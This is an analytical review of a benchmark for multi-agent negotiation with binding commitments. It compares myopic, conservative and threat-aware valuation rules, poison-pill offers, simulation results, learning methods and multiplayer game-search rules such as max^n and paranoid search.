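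Parties may not believe each other's promises, a common obstacle to cooperation that binding commitments remove. For the same reason, the agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* can choose to bind themselves to the plans they propose. But when nobody can withdraw a commitment, mistakes are permanent and a party cannot punish others by taking back what it has given. *Gradualism and irreversibility* analyses a repeated game, similar to the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is irreversible. Cooperation rises gradually and, when payoffs change smoothly, stays below the efficient level. Players receive payoffs throughout the game, so the result may not apply to a game that pays only at the end.

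In small games, a computer can calculate each party's true continuation value by working backwards from the last turn. It finds what the proposer would offer on that turn for every set of commitments the players could have reached. It uses those results to solve the turn before, and continues back to the start. At each turn, the partner compares the offer with what it would eventually get by refusing.

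This method soon becomes impractical. In Benac and colleagues' small games, ten players have one or two actions each, which allows at most about a million combinations of commitments. In their large games, each player has five actions, for a total of fifty. Klein, Faratin and colleagues point out in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003) that fifty yes-or-no issues allow roughly 10¹⁵ contracts, too many to search exhaustively. Players in the large games therefore need a quick way to estimate what a partial deal is worth.

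### How the program generates games

The program makes games more cooperative or more adversarial by changing the players' hidden traits. Suppose there are two traits, and a goal has the values 3 and −1 for them. A player with traits 1 and −1 gets 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 4 points, before the program adds random noise. A player with traits −1 and 1 gets −4, so the two disagree about the goal. Adding 2 to every trait changes their payoffs to 8 and 0.

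Both payoffs rise by 4, twice the sum of the goal's traits. For a goal with traits −2 and −1, the same change lowers both players' payoffs by 6, from −1 and 1 to −7 and −5. Drawing players' traits from a distribution with a positive mean therefore adds a shared component to their payoffs, which makes them agree more about both good and bad goals.

How much two players agree depends on the mean of their traits relative to the spread. If the two are equal, and the goals' traits centre on zero, the correlation between two players' payoffs is about 0.5 before noise. With a mean of zero, the correlation is zero on average but varies between pairs. Benac and colleagues use five or fifteen traits. If the traits are normally distributed, a typical pair's correlation is about ±0.45 with five traits and ±0.26 with fifteen. An adversarial game can therefore contain natural allies as well as natural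 opponents, especially with few traits.

The program sets the payoff profile separately. The options are the three basic profiles and a version of the negative-dominated game with a "poison pill", an attractive offer that includes an avoidable harm. Benac and colleagues also vary the share of all-or-nothing goals, from zero to a half, and the number of actions that a goal needs. In one setting most goals should need a single action, and in the other roughly half should need several. Each combination of settings has 50 random games, for a total of 6,400 small games and 6,400 large ones.

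### The formulas behind the three rules

For a given player, let v be the payoff from a goal when it is complete, and let s be the share of the goal that existing commitments have achieved, from 0 to 1. The myopic rule adds up what the player would get if the negotiation stopped now:

myopic value = Σ s·v (all goals)

The conservative rule adds the part of each liked goal that is still missing:

conservative value = Σ s·v (all goals) + Σ (1 − s)·v (liked goals)

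For a liked goal, s·v and (1 − s)·v add up to v, whatever s is. The formula therefore simplifies to

conservative value = Σ v (liked goals) + Σ s·v (disliked goals)

The first sum is constant, so a deal can change only the second. A conservative player therefore judges a deal entirely by how far it advances the goals that the player dislikes. Benac and colleagues call this rule the "Upper bound" because the player expects to get everything it wants. This optimism makes the player very cautious about which deals it accepts.

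Commitments can only increase s, so a conservative player's estimate can never rise during the negotiation. The best offer it can receive is one that leaves that estimate unchanged. When it proposes, it gives the same value to a deal that achieves all its goals as to no deal at all, so its choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties.

The threat-aware rule, which Benac and colleagues call the "Lower bound", adds the missing part of each goal that poses a credible threat:

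threat-aware value = Σ s·v (all goals) + Σ (1 − s)·v (credible threats)

By the same algebra, this equals

threat-aware value = Σ v (credible threats) + Σ s·v (all other goals)

The player now treats the threatened harms as constant. Its estimate already includes the loss from each, so signing a deal that causes one of them does not lower the estimate. The player therefore stops resisting these harms and concentrates on the gains it can secure. It still resists harms it does not consider credible.

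A goal counts as a credible threat if the player dislikes it and none of the other players who still have to act for it dislike it. Which goals qualify can change as the negotiation proceeds. Suppose Ashby dislikes a quarry that needs commitments from Brook, which wants it, and from a third town, Cole, which dislikes it. While Cole still has to act, the quarry is not a credible threat to Ashby. If Cole signs in return for something else, only Brook's commitment is missing, so the quarry becomes a credible threat. Ashby's estimate then falls by the full harm, even if the quarry is an all-or-nothing goal that has not yet harmed Ashby.

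This test has a gap because it considers only the other players' wishes. If a harmful goal needs action from the player alone, it involves no other player who might object, so the formula counts it as a credible threat. The player then treats a harm that only it could cause as inevitable. The formula also counts harms that need action from both the player and someone else, although the player could block an all-or-nothing goal of this kind by refusing to act.

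Unlike the parties in Nash's theory, the players in the simulation don't declare threats. A player using the rule predicts that the others will do what they already want to do, and accepts worse offers as a result.

### The poison-pill offer

Benac and colleagues illustrate the difference between the rules with an offer that bundles two goals. The proposer, here called Brook, makes the offer to a partner, Ashby. The first goal requires an action from each of them and gives each 30 points. The second requires an action only from Ashby; Brook gains 10 points and Ashby loses 25.

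The table shows Ashby's estimate of its final payoff under each rule. Ashby accepts an offer if the estimate is at least as high as it was before.

| Rule | Before the offer | Both goals | +30 goal alone | −25 goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | 5 | 30 | −25 |
| Conservative | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Threat-aware | −25 | 5 | 5 | −25 |

A myopic Ashby accepts the bundle because 5 points are better than none. A conservative Ashby expects to gain the 30 points anyway, so it values the bundle as a loss of 25 and refuses. It would accept the +30 goal alone, which leaves its estimate unchanged. A threat-aware Ashby expects to lose the 25 points anyway, so it values the bundle as a gain of 30 and accepts. The bundle gives the two towns 45 points in total, compared with 60 from the +30 goal alone.

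The last column shows the effect of the gap in the threat-aware formula. Ashby would agree to the −25 goal for nothing in return, because its estimate stays at −25. Even if the towns had signed the +30 goal separately, Brook could ask for the harmful action on a later turn and get it. If the formula left out harms that only Ashby could cause, a threat-aware Ashby would answer as a myopic one does in this example, still accepting the bundle but refusing the −25 goal alone.

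Benac and colleagues say that Ashby should refuse the bundle, because the +30 goal benefits both towns and will happen anyway. With only two towns negotiating, whether it does depends on who makes the last offer. If Ashby does, it can propose the +30 goal alone, and Brook will accept because the alternative is nothing. Ashby can therefore refuse the bundle earlier and wait. If Brook makes the last offer, it will propose the bundle, and Ashby will accept because 5 points are better than none. Brook can then reject the +30 goal alone on earlier turns, since it expects 40 points by waiting. None of the three formulas accounts for how many turns are left or who will propose next.

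### What would happen without the deal

The three rules are extreme answers to the same question, which is how much of a deal's gain and harm would happen anyway. Suppose another offer gives Ashby a gain of 8 points together with a harm of 10. If Ashby refuses, it still gets the gain later with probability r and still suffers the harm with probability q. Accepting is worth −2 points, and refusing is worth 8r − 10q on average. Ashby should therefore accept if

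10q − 8r ≥ 2

We can write this condition as 8(1 − r) ≥ 10(1 − q), which includes only the gain and harm that the deal itself would cause.

Now suppose each goal depends on one other player, who will bring the goal about if they like it. If that player agrees with Ashby about four goals in five, r is 0.8 and q is 0.2. The table compares the assumptions behind the rules with three levels of agreement between the players.

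| Assumption | r | q | 10q − 8r | Ashby's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| Conservative rule | 1 | 0 | −8 | Refuse |
| Threat-aware rule | 0 | 1 | 10 | Accept |
| Other player agrees on 80% of goals | 0.8 | 0.2 | −4.4 | Refuse |
| Other player agrees on 50% of goals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |
| Other player agrees on 20% of goals | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 | Accept |

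As interests converge, r rises and q falls, so the conservative rule's assumptions become more accurate and the threat-aware rule's become less so. Accepting this offer is the better choice when the other player agrees with Ashby about fewer than 44 per cent of goals.

Refusing is right on average in Benac and colleagues' balanced adversarial games, where players agree on about half the goals. Some pairs are more opposed. Two players whose payoffs correlate at −0.45 would agree on about 35 per cent of goals, so Ashby should accept if the goals depend on such an opponent.

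The myopic rule has an advantage in the middle of this range. If r and q are equal and less than 1, the condition reduces to the myopic test, which is whether the gain is at least as large as the harm. A myopic player wrongly assumes that nothing else will happen, but it can still make the right decision because its errors about future gains and future harms cancel out.

Changing the payoff profile moves r and q in the same direction, while changing alignment moves them in opposite directions. When most goals are good for most players, others will be willing to bring about more of the goals Ashby likes and more of those it dislikes, so r and q both rise. If tastes are unrelated and payoffs are spread evenly between −8 and 30, both are about 0.79. In the matching negative-dominated game, both are about 0.21.

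Goals that need several players are harder to bring about. If a goal needs three other players, and each independently likes it with probability one half, the chance that all three are willing is one in eight. This applies to harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, so r and q both move towards zero, the value the myopic rule assumes.

The conservative rule does not necessarily do well when interests are closely aligned. Many goals need the player's own action, so they cannot happen unless it signs something. The value of r also depends on how the other players behave. If they all expect their shared goals to come about anyway, none has a reason to start work on them, so the goals do not come about.

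Alignment also affects which offers players receive. A proposer who wants to add a harm to a deal must benefit from it, or at least not be hurt by it. A proposer who shares Ashby's dislikes will have less reason to make such an offer, so Ashby will less often face a choice on which the rules conflict.

### Linear and all-or-nothing goals

If every goal is linear, each action is worth a fixed amount to each player, whatever else the players have signed. This amount is the player's payoff from each goal divided by the number of actions the goal needs, summed over all the goals the action serves. Since commitments are binding, a myopic player keeps whatever gain it sees when it accepts a deal. It judges what each action contributes correctly, but it can still accept a poison pill or miss a better deal.

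When a goal is all-or-nothing, the value of one action depends on whether the other required actions follow. Suppose a harbour wall is worth 12 points to each of three towns, and all three must commit before it can be built. Each town that commits also gets roadworks, which lower its score by 2 points and do not affect the other towns. If the towns build the wall, each finishes with 10 points. But only a proposer and one partner can sign on each turn, so the deal takes at least two turns.

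The table shows how the first two signatures change the estimate of each town that signs.

| Type of goal | Myopic | Conservative | Threat-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +6 | −2 | +8 |
| All-or-nothing | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If the wall's benefit is linear, two signatures bring each town 8 points, which is more than the roadworks cost. Myopic towns sign, and the third town then has a reason to follow. If the benefit is all-or-nothing, the first two towns see only the cost, so myopic towns never start signing. Conservative towns refuse in both cases because they expect the wall anyway and count only the cost of the roadworks.

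Threat-aware towns do not object to signing in either case. Benac and colleagues say that this rule can be useful when short-term sacrifices lead to larger gains later. But in this example, the willingness to invest comes from the gap in the formula. The town has already counted the roadworks as a loss, although only the town can cause that harm. Without this gap, the threat-aware estimates would be the same as the myopic ones. The gap gets the harbour wall built, but it also leads Ashby to accept the −25 goal in return for nothing.

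According to *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), most models of automated negotiation assume that an agent's payoff is linear, meaning a weighted sum over separate issues, although efficient agreements are much harder to find when issues depend on one another.

In an earlier experiment by Klein and colleagues, two computer agents negotiated a contract with 100 possible clauses. A mediator proposed a random contract and then changed one clause at a time, keeping a change only if both agents voted for it. Agents who voted only for immediate improvements reached an average of 98 per cent of the highest possible total payoff when the clauses were independent, but 87 per cent when the value of a clause depended on which others were in the contract.

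The dependent contracts closely resemble Benac and colleagues' all-or-nothing goals. Each pair of clauses had a random positive or negative value, which an agent received only if both clauses were in the contract. One important difference is that Klein and colleagues' mediator could remove a clause it had added earlier, while players in Benac and colleagues' game cannot correct a mistake this way.

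Klein and colleagues also tested agents that sometimes accepted a worse contract, especially early in the talks. Two of these agents reached 98 per cent of the highest total, and each got 84 per cent of its own best possible payoff. Two agents that accepted only improvements got about 73 per cent each. But when the two types negotiated with each other, the agent that sometimes accepted a worse contract got 51 per cent and the other got 99 per cent. The choice between these strategies is a prisoner's dilemma, since each agent does better by accepting only immediate improvements, whatever the other does.

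A flexible agent could identify a stubborn one from its votes only after several hundred proposals, but the agents had settled about half the total payoff within the first hundred. Klein and colleagues got around this by letting the mediator take the risks, sometimes continuing to work on a contract the agents had rejected in case further changes improved it. When the agents also reported whether their votes were strong or weak, the total payoff rose to about 99 per cent of the maximum.

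Agents could then gain by exaggerating, so the mediator also limited how often one agent could override the other's objection. Under this limit, honest agents did better than those that exaggerated. The method depends on being able to explore a bad contract without signing it, which Benac and colleagues' binding commitments do not allow.

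## Simulation results under aligned and opposed interests

Benac and colleagues tested the myopic, conservative and threat-aware rules in small computer-generated games, in larger ones, and in games based on materials from a climate role-play exercise. In the large games, the best rule depends on both the payoff profile and the alignment of interests. When most goals are good for the players, the threat-aware rule does best in adversarial games but does worse than the myopic rule in cooperative ones. When most goals are bad, the conservative rule does best in adversarial games, but it does best in cooperative games only if some offers contain poison pills. In balanced games, the myopic rule does best whether interests are aligned or opposed.

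### Small games scored against perfect play

The small and large games both have ten players and fifteen goals. In the small games, Benac and colleagues score each rule by its error, the total distance between the players' payoffs and those under perfect self-interested play.

The myopic rule has the lowest error in balanced games, the conservative rule in negative-dominated games, and the threat-aware rule in positive-dominated games. In ordinary negative-dominated games, the myopic rule is often about as accurate as the conservative one, but the conservative rule is clearly more accurate when there are poison pills. In positive-dominated games, the conservative rule's errors are so large that Benac and colleagues left them off their chart to keep the other results readable.

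Errors are larger in adversarial games than in cooperative games under every payoff profile, and they generally grow with the share of all-or-nothing goals. Balanced games are the hardest overall, and are also where players with unrelated tastes disagree most often.

Benac and colleagues name one best rule for each payoff profile in the small games and do not mention any change in the best rule when interests are aligned. The evidence for the reversal in positive-dominated games therefore comes only from the large games. The results may differ because the small games are scored by closeness to perfect play and the large games by group total. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation departs from perfect play but gives the group a higher total. Scoring the small games by group total as well would show whether the reversal depends on the measure or on the size of the game.

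### Large games scored by the group's gain

Perfect play is too hard to compute in the large games, so Benac and colleagues score each rule by the group's gain over no negotiation. In that baseline, each player separately chooses the commitments that would give it the highest payoff if no other player did anything. A negative score means the players would have done better in total without negotiating.

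The table shows the average score of each rule. Every figure covers 800 games, spread evenly over four different shares of all-or-nothing goals.

| Payoff profile | Alignment | Myopic | Conservative | Threat-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Adversarial | 14.45 ± 2.07 | −14.48 ± 2.40 | −34.09 ± 4.63 |
| Balanced | Cooperative | 9.05 ± 1.40 | −49.53 ± 3.30 | −13.51 ± 1.89 |
| Negative-dominated | Adversarial | 5.69 ± 1.48 | 12.39 ± 1.74 | −185.82 ± 6.66 |
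| Negative-dominated | Cooperative | 4.43 ± 0.56 | 3.09 ± 0.56 | −2.93 ± 0.96 |
| Negative-dominated, poison pill | Adversarial | −12.81 ± 1.66 | 11.55 ± 1.64 | −196.56 ± 5.95 |
| Negative-dominated, poison pill | Cooperative | −3.96 ± 0.58 | 2.47 ± 0.52 | −24.72 ± 1.33 |
| Positive-dominated | Adversarial | 46.85 ± 2.25 | −260.52 ± 9.77 | 53.72 ± 2.33 |
| Positive-dominated | Cooperative | 3.05 ± 0.55 | −252.63 ± 9.59 | −3.93 ± 0.73 |

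The error figures here differ from those in the paper's main table. Benac and colleagues label the table's figures as standard errors, but those figures match the standard deviation of the four averages for different shares of all-or-nothing goals. They therefore show how much the score depends on the type of goal, not how precisely 800 games measure it. For example, the main table gives the conservative rule −260.52 ± 239.92 in adversarial positive-dominated games, which looks inconclusive. The four averages behind it range from about −5 to −567, each with a standard error of 27 or less.

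The errors above combine the standard errors from the paper's appendix, assuming the four sets of games are independent. If the sets share random seeds, the true errors could be up to about twice as large.

### What alignment changes

In adversarial positive-dominated games, the threat-aware rule scores 53.72 and the myopic rule 46.85. In cooperative ones, the threat-aware rule scores −3.93 and the myopic rule 3.05. If we treat the averages as independent, the first gap is only about twice its standard error, while the second is more than seven times its standard error. The evidence that the threat-aware rule trails when interests are aligned is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads when they are opposed. In the adversarial games, however, it leads at all four shares of all-or-nothing goals, by 5.5 to 8 points. All the rules play the same games, so comparing them game by game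 would probably be more precise, but Benac and colleagues compare each rule only with the baseline.

The conservative rule leads by 6.70 points in ordinary adversarial negative-dominated games. In the cooperative versions, the myopic rule leads by 1.34 points, which is less than two standard errors, so the two are roughly level. When poison pills are added, the conservative rule leads by 24.36 points in adversarial games and 6.43 in cooperative ones. Aligned interests reduce the damage from these offers but do not remove it, because the program adds the pills to both kinds of game. A player who mostly agrees with the others therefore still has reason to check whether an attractive offer includes an avoidable harm.

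The winning margins are small. Ten players share each total, so a 7-point lead is less than 1 point per player, while a single goal can earn one player 30. The losses are much larger. The threat-aware rule lowers the group's total by 186 points in adversarial negative-dominated games, and the conservative rule lowers it by about 250 in positive-dominated games under both alignments.

In balanced games, the conservative rule's score falls from −14.48 to −49.53 as interests converge, while the threat-aware rule's score rises from −34.09 to −13.51. This is surprising because converging interests should make the conservative rule's assumptions about what others want more accurate and the threat-aware rule's less accurate. A more accurate assumption does not lead to a better result here because every player makes the same assumption and acts on it.

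### Why the threat-aware rule does well and badly

Benac and colleagues attribute the threat-aware rule's success in positive-dominated games to its emphasis on securing gains early, before anything can go wrong. Another explanation is that the rule makes players give way, and the score includes what everyone else gains as a result. This explanation also accounts for the rule's failures.

Suppose payoffs are spread evenly over their range and the two parties' tastes are unrelated. The table shows the average effect on each party when a threat-aware Ashby lets through a goal that it dislikes and the proposer likes.

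| Payoff profile | Ashby | Proposer | Eight other players | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-dominated | −4 | +15 | +88 | +99 |
| Balanced | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative-dominated | −15 | +4 | −88 | −99 |

The threat-aware scores in adversarial games follow the same order, at 53.72 in positive-dominated games, −34.09 in balanced games and −185.82 in negative-dominated games. Giving way helps the group when most bystanders benefit and hurts it when most of them suffer.

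This account also fits the results in cooperative games. In these games, if Ashby dislikes a goal, the others are more likely to dislike it too. In a positive-dominated game, a correlation of 0.5 between players' payoffs would reduce each bystander's average gain from 11 points to about 3.5, and a correlation above roughly 0.73 would turn it into a loss. In a negative-dominated game, fewer players want to propose a goal that most of the group dislikes, so Ashby has fewer chances to give way. The threat-aware rule's loss shrinks from 186 points to 3.

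If this explanation is right, the figure of 53.72 is not evidence that planning around threats protects the player who does it. In the example, Ashby loses 4 points and the gain goes to the other nine players. Individual payoffs, unlike group totals, could settle whether it does, because players who give way too readily should do badly on the goals they dislike.

The results by goal type give little evidence that the threat-aware rule benefits from its willingness to make short-term sacrifices, another of its supposed advantages. If that willingness mattered much, the rule should do better relative to the myopic rule as all-or-nothing goals become more common. In cooperative positive-dominated games, it trails the myopic rule by 6.6 points when every goal is linear and by 6.4 when half are all-or-nothing. In adversarial balanced games, the same change in goals increases its deficit from 42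 points to 54. In adversarial positive-dominated games, its lead rises from 6.1 points to 7.8, but that increase is well within the error.

### Whether the choice of rule matters less when interests are aligned

Benac and colleagues conclude that the differences between the rules narrow in cooperative games, because aligned incentives reduce the need for conservative or threat-aware reasoning. As a test of this conclusion, the next table gives the gap between the best and worst scores, first for all three rules and then without the conservative one.

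| Payoff profile | All three, adversarial | All three, cooperative | Myopic and threat-aware, adversarial | Myopic and threat-aware, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 48.5 | 58.6 | 48.5 | 22.6 |
| Negative-dominated | 198.2 | 7.4 | 191.5 | 7.4 |
| Negative-dominated, poison pill | 208.1 | 27.2 | 183.8 | 20.8 |
| Positive-dominated | 314.2 | 255.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The gap narrows sharply in both kinds of negative-dominated game. In balanced games it widens if we include the conservative rule, and in positive-dominated games it remains above 250 points. The results support the claim better if we exclude the conservative rule, although in positive-dominated games the gap stays the same size and reverses direction.

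The claim holds in a narrower form. Aligned interests make it safer to use the myopic rule everywhere, but they do not make every rule safe. Switching from the myopic rule to the best available rule gains the group up to 24 points in adversarial games but at most 6 in cooperative games, and in cooperative games it helps only where there are poison pills.

Some of the narrowing may come from the measure itself. When players want the same things, many of the actions they would take alone also help the others, so the baseline may already be close to the best possible total. The myopic scores are consistent with this. In cooperative positive-dominated games, the myopic rule gains 1.07 points when all goals are linear and 4.49 when half are all-or-nothing. In cooperative balanced games, its gain rises from 4.23 to 13.44. All-or-nothing goals that no player can complete alone leave more to gain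 from negotiation. In adversarial balanced games, the myopic gain stays between about 13 and 15 points for all goal types.

A fairer comparison would divide each gain by the largest gain possible in that game. A gain of 3 points out of a possible 5 would then rank above a gain of 47 out of 500. Benac and colleagues describe a method for finding the highest total payoff, which could supply the missing maximum gain.

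### Are conservative players waiting for one another?

The conservative rule's losses in positive-dominated games could come from players waiting for one another, since each expects the goals it likes to come about anyway. Alignment would make little difference, because most players like most goals in these games even when their tastes are unrelated.

The results by share of all-or-nothing goals support part of this explanation.

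| Share of all-or-nothing goals | Conservative score, adversarial | Conservative score, cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.61 ± 4.33 | −24.66 ± 5.01 |
| 15 per cent | −158.20 ± 15.73 | −154.20 ± 15.44 |
| 30 per cent | −312.01 ± 22.79 | −303.84 ± 22.34 |
| 50 per cent | −567.25 ± 27.25 | −527.84 ± 26.60 |

Conservative players must be signing many agreements when all goals are linear, because they finish only 5 points below the baseline in adversarial games and 25 below it in cooperative ones. With payoffs spread evenly between −8 and 30, a completed goal is worth about 110 points to ten players together. Players acting alone would complete several such goals, so a group that signed nothing should lose heavily here too, finishing hundreds of points below the baseline.

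They can do so because the rule makes them indifferent to progress rather than opposed to it, so the deals they propose depend partly on how the program breaks ties. A missing signature removes only part of a linear goal's value but all of an all-or-nothing goal's value, which would explain why the losses grow with the share of all-or-nothing goals.

It does not fully explain the size of the extra losses. A goal that needs only one action yields the same points whether the program labels it linear or all-or-nothing, so the extra losses should come from goals that need several actions. When half of the fifteen goals are all-or-nothing, perhaps two or three of them should need more than one action, given the generator's settings. Dividing a loss of more than 500 points among so few goals gives about 200 points each, nearly twice what an average goal is worth. Something else in the program probably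 contributes, possibly the way it breaks ties.

Waiting for others may therefore be part of the problem, but the scores do not show that it is the whole cause. A direct test would have conservative players choose, among offers they value equally, the one that makes the most progress. If this eliminated the losses, the cause would be how players choose between equally valued offers, not their caution about harm.

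The balanced games also give some support to the waiting explanation. The conservative rule does worse in cooperative games at every share of all-or-nothing goals, scoring −88.40 against −30.14 when half the goals are all-or-nothing. Players with similar tastes share more goals that they can leave unfinished.

### Games built from climate role-play papers

Benac and colleagues also built five games from position papers written for the Harvard Negotiation Challenge, an exercise in which participants play countries at a climate conference. Each game has 22 players and 45 goals and lasts about 200 rounds. Most goals are good for most players, and most are linear.

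| Rule | Average gain over no negotiation | Standard deviation across the five games |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-aware | 26.61 | 9.82 |
| Myopic | 18.90 | 7.57 |
| Conservative | −82.67 | 51.36 |

The order matches the one in the adversarial positive-dominated games, where the threat-aware rule leads, and not the one in the cooperative games. But Benac and colleagues did not vary alignment in the climate games, so the match cannot show that opposed interests are the reason. The lead of 7.71 points is also about as large as the variation between games and amounts to about a third of a point per country.

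The five games are versions of the same exercise. A language model read the same position papers five times, with the same list of goals. Each time, it extracted the countries' possible actions, the value they placed on each goal and the actions each goal needed. Benac and colleagues repeated the process to find out how much the result depended on the model's random variation.

The renderings differed a good deal. On average, two renderings shared 32 per cent of their combined list of actions by exact wording, and 55 per cent after a program merged phrases with similar meanings. The overlap in what each goal required was lower, at 26 per cent even after merging. The values that countries placed on goals matched exactly in 57.5 per cent of cases.

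The standard deviations therefore measure differences in how a language model read one set of papers, and don't indicate how well the rules would do in another negotiation, such as one on trade or disarmament. The rules' average order has some support across quite different readings of the same material, so it is less likely to be an accident of one transcription.

The position papers are another source of doubt. People playing countries wrote them, and Benac and colleagues treat them as realistic inputs to a role-play, not as national policy. A negotiator may also overstate a demand in a position paper to leave room for concessions, and the payoffs would then reflect an opening position more than a real preference.

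One version of the paper includes a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, as a negotiator in these games. Without task-specific training, the model received the rules, everyone's payoffs and the commitments made so far, and proposed a deal each turn. The group finished 2,237 points below the no-negotiation baseline, far behind even the conservative rule. The model could propose up to three new commitments per player per turn, one more than the limit in the generated games. Commitments are binding, so bad proposals could do lasting damage. The result covers one small model with one set of instructions, and much stronger models have appeared since.

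### Two learning methods with little training

The three rules start with a full description of the game. Benac and colleagues also tested two methods that learn only from the course of each game and the payoffs at the end. One, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gradually makes a program more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than expected. The other first explores the game without trying to earn a high payoff, then uses the recorded games to predict which choices will lead to one. In both methods, all the players share one neural network.

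PPO and the exploration method learned from the same ten five-player games, all balanced and adversarial. PPO trained for 250 episodes and the exploration method for 100, which took one or two hours in total on a single consumer graphics card. This is very little training. In *Application of Self-Play Reinforcement Learning to a Four-Player Game of Imperfect Information* (2018), a PPO program played about 3 million games, 12,000 times the 250 episodes used here. Learning is also harder when payoffs arrive only at the end, because the program has to work out which of many earlier deals produced them.

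PPO was a reasonable choice of method. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs and found that those designed for adversarial games with hidden information did no better than PPO and similar general-purpose methods. The comparison gives no reason to blame the algorithm for a poor result in the benchmark, but the games differ, because players in the benchmark know each other's payoffs and can gain together. The study trained only on balanced adversarial games, so it provides no evidence about aligned interests. PPO had only 250 episodes of practice in the benchmark, so its score cannot show what a well-trained negotiator could achieve.

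### Limits of the benchmark's design

The benchmark uses self-play, so its scores show what happens when every player follows the same rule. They do not show which strategy is best for a single party when others may plan differently. That would require testing strategies against each other. A threat-aware player who gives way easily may raise the total in a group of similar players but be exploited by myopic ones. A conservative player may do well if others are willing to complete the goals it leaves to them.

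Group totals also don't show who gains. A score of 50 could mean 5 points for each of ten players, or 95 for one player and a loss of 5 for each of the others. Benac and colleagues suggest alternative measures, including the smallest individual gain and the share of players who benefit. Either would help show whether a rule's success depends on some players sacrificing for others.

The generated games have only two levels of alignment, so they show that the best rule can change but not where it changes. The switch from threat-aware to myopic in positive-dominated games might happen gradually or at a particular level of agreement. Games in which the mean of the hidden traits rises in small steps would fill in the middle of the range. The benchmark also does not test the rules between parties whose interests are close to directly opposed, because players in the adversarial games have unrelated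 tastes on average. Testing more strongly opposed tastes would require a different way of generating payoffs.

Finally, every player in the simulations knows what all the others want. Myopic and conservative players need only their own payoffs to value a deal, but a threat-aware player must also know which harms the others would be willing to cause. The simulations therefore leave out a difficulty that threat-aware players would face in most real negotiations, where the other side may hide its preferences or bluff about them. Benac and colleagues propose games with hidden payoffs as a next step. In such games, a threat-aware player could give in to an empty threat or overlook a credible one.

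## Tournaments between planning rules in board games and automated bargaining

In Benac and colleagues' simulations, every player uses the same rule, whereas tournaments put different strategies into the same game and can show which one does best for its user. In board games, programs that plan for hostile opponents have often beaten programs that expect opponents to pursue their own interests. Much of that advantage comes from faster calculation, and it usually disappears when the programs calculate equally fast. In automated bargaining, a simple strategy that ignores what the other side wants has matched far more elaborate ones, which suggests the standard tests are too easy to show much about planning.

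### Worst-case planning

Suppose a firm can enter a joint venture that earns it 4 points if its partner helps and nothing otherwise. Acting alone earns it 3 points whatever the partner does. A worst-case planner compares 0 with 3 and acts alone. A planner who thinks the partner will help with probability p expects 4p points from the venture, so joining is better only if p is above 3/4.

The firm loses 1 point by acting alone if the partner would certainly have helped, but 3 points by joining if the partner certainly won't. It also has more reason to be cautious when it needs help from more partners. If each partner helps independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them help is 0.81 with two partners and 0.73 with three. The firm should join if it needs two partners and act alone if it needs three.

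When interests are directly opposed, the partner gains by withholding help, so the worst case is also the likely one. The hot-dog vendors therefore use worst-case planning in the opposed part of their game. As interests converge, p rises, and a worst-case planner turns down more ventures that would have succeeded.

### Two ways to predict the other players

A game-playing program looks ahead by listing its possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. It estimates how good each resulting position is for every player, then works backwards to choose a move. In a two-player game with one winner, the opponent's best reply is also the worst one for the program. With three or more players this is no longer true, so the program has to assume something about how the others will choose.

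The max^n rule, from 1986, models every player as choosing the move that is best for itself, while the paranoid rule, from 2000, models all the other players as combining to make the program's score as low as possible.

*Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games* (Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, 2009) gives a small example in which the two rules choose different moves. Player 1 moves first, then Player 2 picks one of two replies. Each cell gives the scores of Players 1, 2 and 3.

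| Player 1's move | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5, 3, 2 | 7, 2, 1 |
| b | 3, 5, 2 | 6, 4, 0 |
| c | 6, 4, 0 | 2, 3, 5 |

Player 2 always scores higher with the first reply, so a max^n player expects that reply and chooses c, for 6 points. A paranoid player expects the reply that leaves it with the fewest points. The three moves are then worth 5, 3 and 2 points, so it chooses a.

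The choice between a and c is the same as in the joint venture, with 2 points added to every payoff. Player 1 gets 5 points from a whether Player 2 is self-interested or hostile, while c gives 6 points if Player 2 is self-interested and 2 if it is hostile. Player 1 should choose c only if it is more than three-quarters sure that Player 2 is self-interested.

Player 2 would have to accept 3 points instead of 4 to punish c, so the punishment is not a credible threat, but a paranoid player still plans for it. Benac and colleagues' threat-aware rule is closer to max^n in this respect because it counts only the harms that others would be willing to cause.

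### Is the paranoid rule right, or just faster?

In 2002 the computer scientist Nathan Sturtevant, who had co-introduced the paranoid rule, played it against max^n in several games. The paranoid rule won by a wide margin in Chinese Checkers, a race to move pieces across a board, and by a smaller one in Hearts, a card game in which players avoid penalty points. The two rules were evenly matched in Spades, another card game.

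The paranoid rule also saves time, so these results do not show that the other players were hostile. In the example above, suppose a paranoid program has already worked out that a is worth 5 points, then finds a reply to b that leaves it with 3. It assumes Player 2 will do at least that much damage, so b cannot be better than a, and the program can skip, or "prune", the other reply. A max^n program has to check that reply, because Player 2 might prefer it. Baier and Kaisers (2020) found in *Opponent-Pruning Paranoid Search* that in four-player Chinese Checkers, a paranoid program examined about a tenth as many positions as a max^n program when both looked two or three moves ahead. It can use the time it saves to look further ahead.

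Nijssen and Winands, in *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, tested the rules with and without this advantage. They first used a conventional search that allows pruning, then put the same assumptions into Monte Carlo tree search, which does not prune in this way. Benac and colleagues use the latter method to choose negotiating partners. The table shows the percentage of games each rule won with five seconds per move. The remaining wins went to a third rule, Best-Reply Search.

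| Game | Max^n, with pruning | Paranoid, with pruning | Max^n, Monte Carlo | Paranoid, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers, 3 players | 0.0 | 25.9 | 54.2 | 19.0 |
| Chinese Checkers, 6 players | 24.2 | 11.2 | 63.6 | 18.9 |
| Focus, 4 players | 7.3 | 28.9 | 41.6 | 28.3 |
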